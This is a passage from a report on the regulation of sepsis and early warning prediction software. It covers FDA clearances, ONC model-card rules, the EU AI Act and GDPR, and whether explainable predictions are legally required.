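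| Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device | Cleared April 2026 | 115, including medications, procedures and requests for specialists | "Sepsis Risk High" flag and factors that may have contributed |

The FDA has also cleared tools for intensive care, including Etiometry's risk indices and CLEWICU, which received a clearance in January 2024 (FDA, 2024). Etiometry warns that its indices may contradict each other and that staff should not base decisions on them alone (FDA, 2026).

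The public summaries vary in detail. The Rothman Index summary, copied in Innolitics' *PeraServer and PeraTrend*, lists the inputs and relies on three published studies of past patients. The eCART summary is much fuller, giving sensitivity, specificity and PPV at two thresholds, and separate results by race and by illness. Among patients with COVID-19, about 15% of the scores not followed by deterioration reached the moderate-risk threshold, against 7% overall, although the summary describes performance as comparable across illnesses. A hospital expecting many COVID-19 patients could use those figures to prepare for more false alarms, but no explanation of a single alert would show that the rate is higher for these patients.

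The FDA (2024) order authorising the ImmunoScore also sets rules for later sepsis software. Companies must test the software on representative patients who were not in the training data, report results for subgroups, and check that users interpret the output correctly. The labelling must explain how to read the output and when the software may perform poorly. After launch, companies must monitor accuracy and have a procedure for telling users how well the product currently performs. The FDA lists over-reliance as a risk and addresses it through labelling and tests with users. Neither these rules nor the equivalent ones for eCART require the software to give reasons for individual predictions.

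Bayesian Health, a company with ties to the TREWS researchers, provides explanations anyway. According to the FDA's clearance documents (2026), its software shows a summary of clinical factors "potentially contributing" to each flag. That wording is suitably cautious, but a doctor may still read the summary as a diagnosis.

For FDA clearance, Bayesian Health compared its product with the ImmunoScore, although its product monitors all adult patients continuously and the ImmunoScore gives a single result for patients with a suspected infection. The FDA accepted that the two were substantially equivalent, but this doesn't mean that they are equally accurate or that either one saves lives.

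Many hospitals use sepsis software that the FDA has never reviewed. As of June 2026, Innolitics' *Software Device To Aid In The Prediction Or Diagnosis Of Sepsis* listed only the ImmunoScore and the Bayesian Health product in the FDA's category for sepsis software, and not the Epic Sepsis Model.

### Model cards in hospital record systems

A separate American rule covers predictive tools in certified health record software, whether or not the tools are medical devices. The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification programme. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified systems, according to the National Law Review.

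This rule, known as HTI-1, requires companies that include a predictive tool in their certified software to give users information about it. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that this information should help users judge whether the tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. The rule defines predictive tools as models that derive relationships from training data, so it covers learned scores but not NEWS2, because experts chose the points in NEWS2.

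HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the information companies had to provide by 31 December 2024, including who developed and funded the tool, what it is for, which uses are out of scope, and what data the developers used to train and test it. Users must be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen or through a link. This "model card" describes the model and gives some help in interpreting its output. It is the same for every patient, so a nurse cannot use it to find out why one patient's score is high.

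ONC's proposed HTI-5 rule would remove the model cards. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the agency cites a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compares the cards to nutrition labels. Both views may be partly right, because bedside staff may never open a model card, but the committee that buys a score or sets its threshold needs the information.

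In August 2026, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* still described the removal of the 2024 requirements as a proposal. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* shows that the removal would take effect with the final rule, so the requirements stay in force until then. If ONC removes them, hospitals will have less public information about the many scores that the FDA has not reviewed.

### High-risk software under the EU AI Act

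Most learned early warning scores will count as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act of 2024. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an independent body to assess it. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) usually requires such an assessment for software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. A simple NEWS2 calculator may also be a medical device, but it is probably not an AI system because people wrote all its rules.

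The AI Act has a second list of high-risk uses, which includes triage of emergency patients. A score that is used to set the order in which an emergency department sees patients could also fall under this list, but one that monitors patients on a ward probably would not.

Three articles of the Act deal with explanation:

- Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. They must also describe any technical features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable".
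- Article 14 requires human oversight. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it.
- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The hospital would have to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

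Article 86 comes closest to requiring reasons for an individual case, but it applies only to systems on the second list, which would include some emergency triage software but not most ward scores. It also concerns the hospital's decision, which may rest on an examination, a scan and the patient's wishes as well as the score, so a list of the model's most influential inputs would explain only part of it.

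Articles 13 and 14 do not require a particular explanation method, such as SHAP. A developer could argue that clear risk bands, tested accuracy and training are enough for staff to interpret a score. A regulator might instead expect some explanation of the inputs behind each alert, since staff need to recognise when to override it. Courts and regulators have not yet settled how much explanation the articles require for a ward score.

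### Later deadlines and overlapping device law

These requirements were due to apply from August 2026 to systems on the second list, and from August 2027 to those in regulated products such as medical devices. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* postponed both dates. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the second list and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The National Law Review names medical devices among those products, so the requirements will apply to most ward scores from August 2028.

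Scores already on the market by then are largely exempt from the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. This could matter a good deal for learned scores, because developers and hospitals keep refitting them and it is not obvious when new weights count as a significant change.

In the meantime, device law requires developers to show that their software performs as intended, disclose its risks and limitations, and supply instructions. It does not require them to give reasons for each prediction. Developers will be able to combine the AI Act's checks with the existing device assessment. The July regulation also clarifies how the Act fits with sector rules, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

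The division could change again. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published in December 2025, would revise medical device law. It would also move medical devices to a part of the AI Act's list of product laws where most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly. Lawmakers could then add similar requirements to device law, but developers cannot yet know what they would be.

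### The data protection regulation

Patients can use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, without waiting for the AI Act. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement if they have legal or similarly significant effects. People can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice has read these provisions broadly. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it held that people are entitled to learn how the company actually used their data to reach the result, and that a formula alone is not enough. The Court suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result, which is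 a counterfactual explanation.

These cases concerned credit, and a ward alert usually differs because a nurse or doctor examines the patient before deciding anything. But if a hospital used a score alone to decide who got the last intensive-care bed, a refused patient would have a much stronger claim. The same might be true if staff approved the software's ranking without looking at the patients.

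### Do explainable predictions make compliance possible?

The FDA's rules for the ImmunoScore and eCART require evidence of accuracy and guidance on interpretation, and a company can meet them without explaining any single score. In Europe, a ward score can also satisfy device law without individual explanations. Lauritsen and colleagues present explainable predictions as making compliance with legal requirements possible, which is too strong as a general claim.

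Explanations could still help less urgent software qualify for the American exemption, help European staff decide when to override an alert, or help a hospital answer a patient's request. The xAI-EWS display is poorly suited to answering patients because it cannot reliably separate measurements that raised the risk from those that lowered it. It also doesn't show how a different measurement would have changed the result, which is the kind of information the Court of Justice suggested providing.

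Before putting xAI-EWS on the market, its developers would need evidence that the coloured dots on its display don't provide. They tested it only on past Danish patients. Regulators would want to know how it performs on the patients it is meant for, how staff should interpret a 76% risk of sepsis, and how the developers will notice if its accuracy falls.
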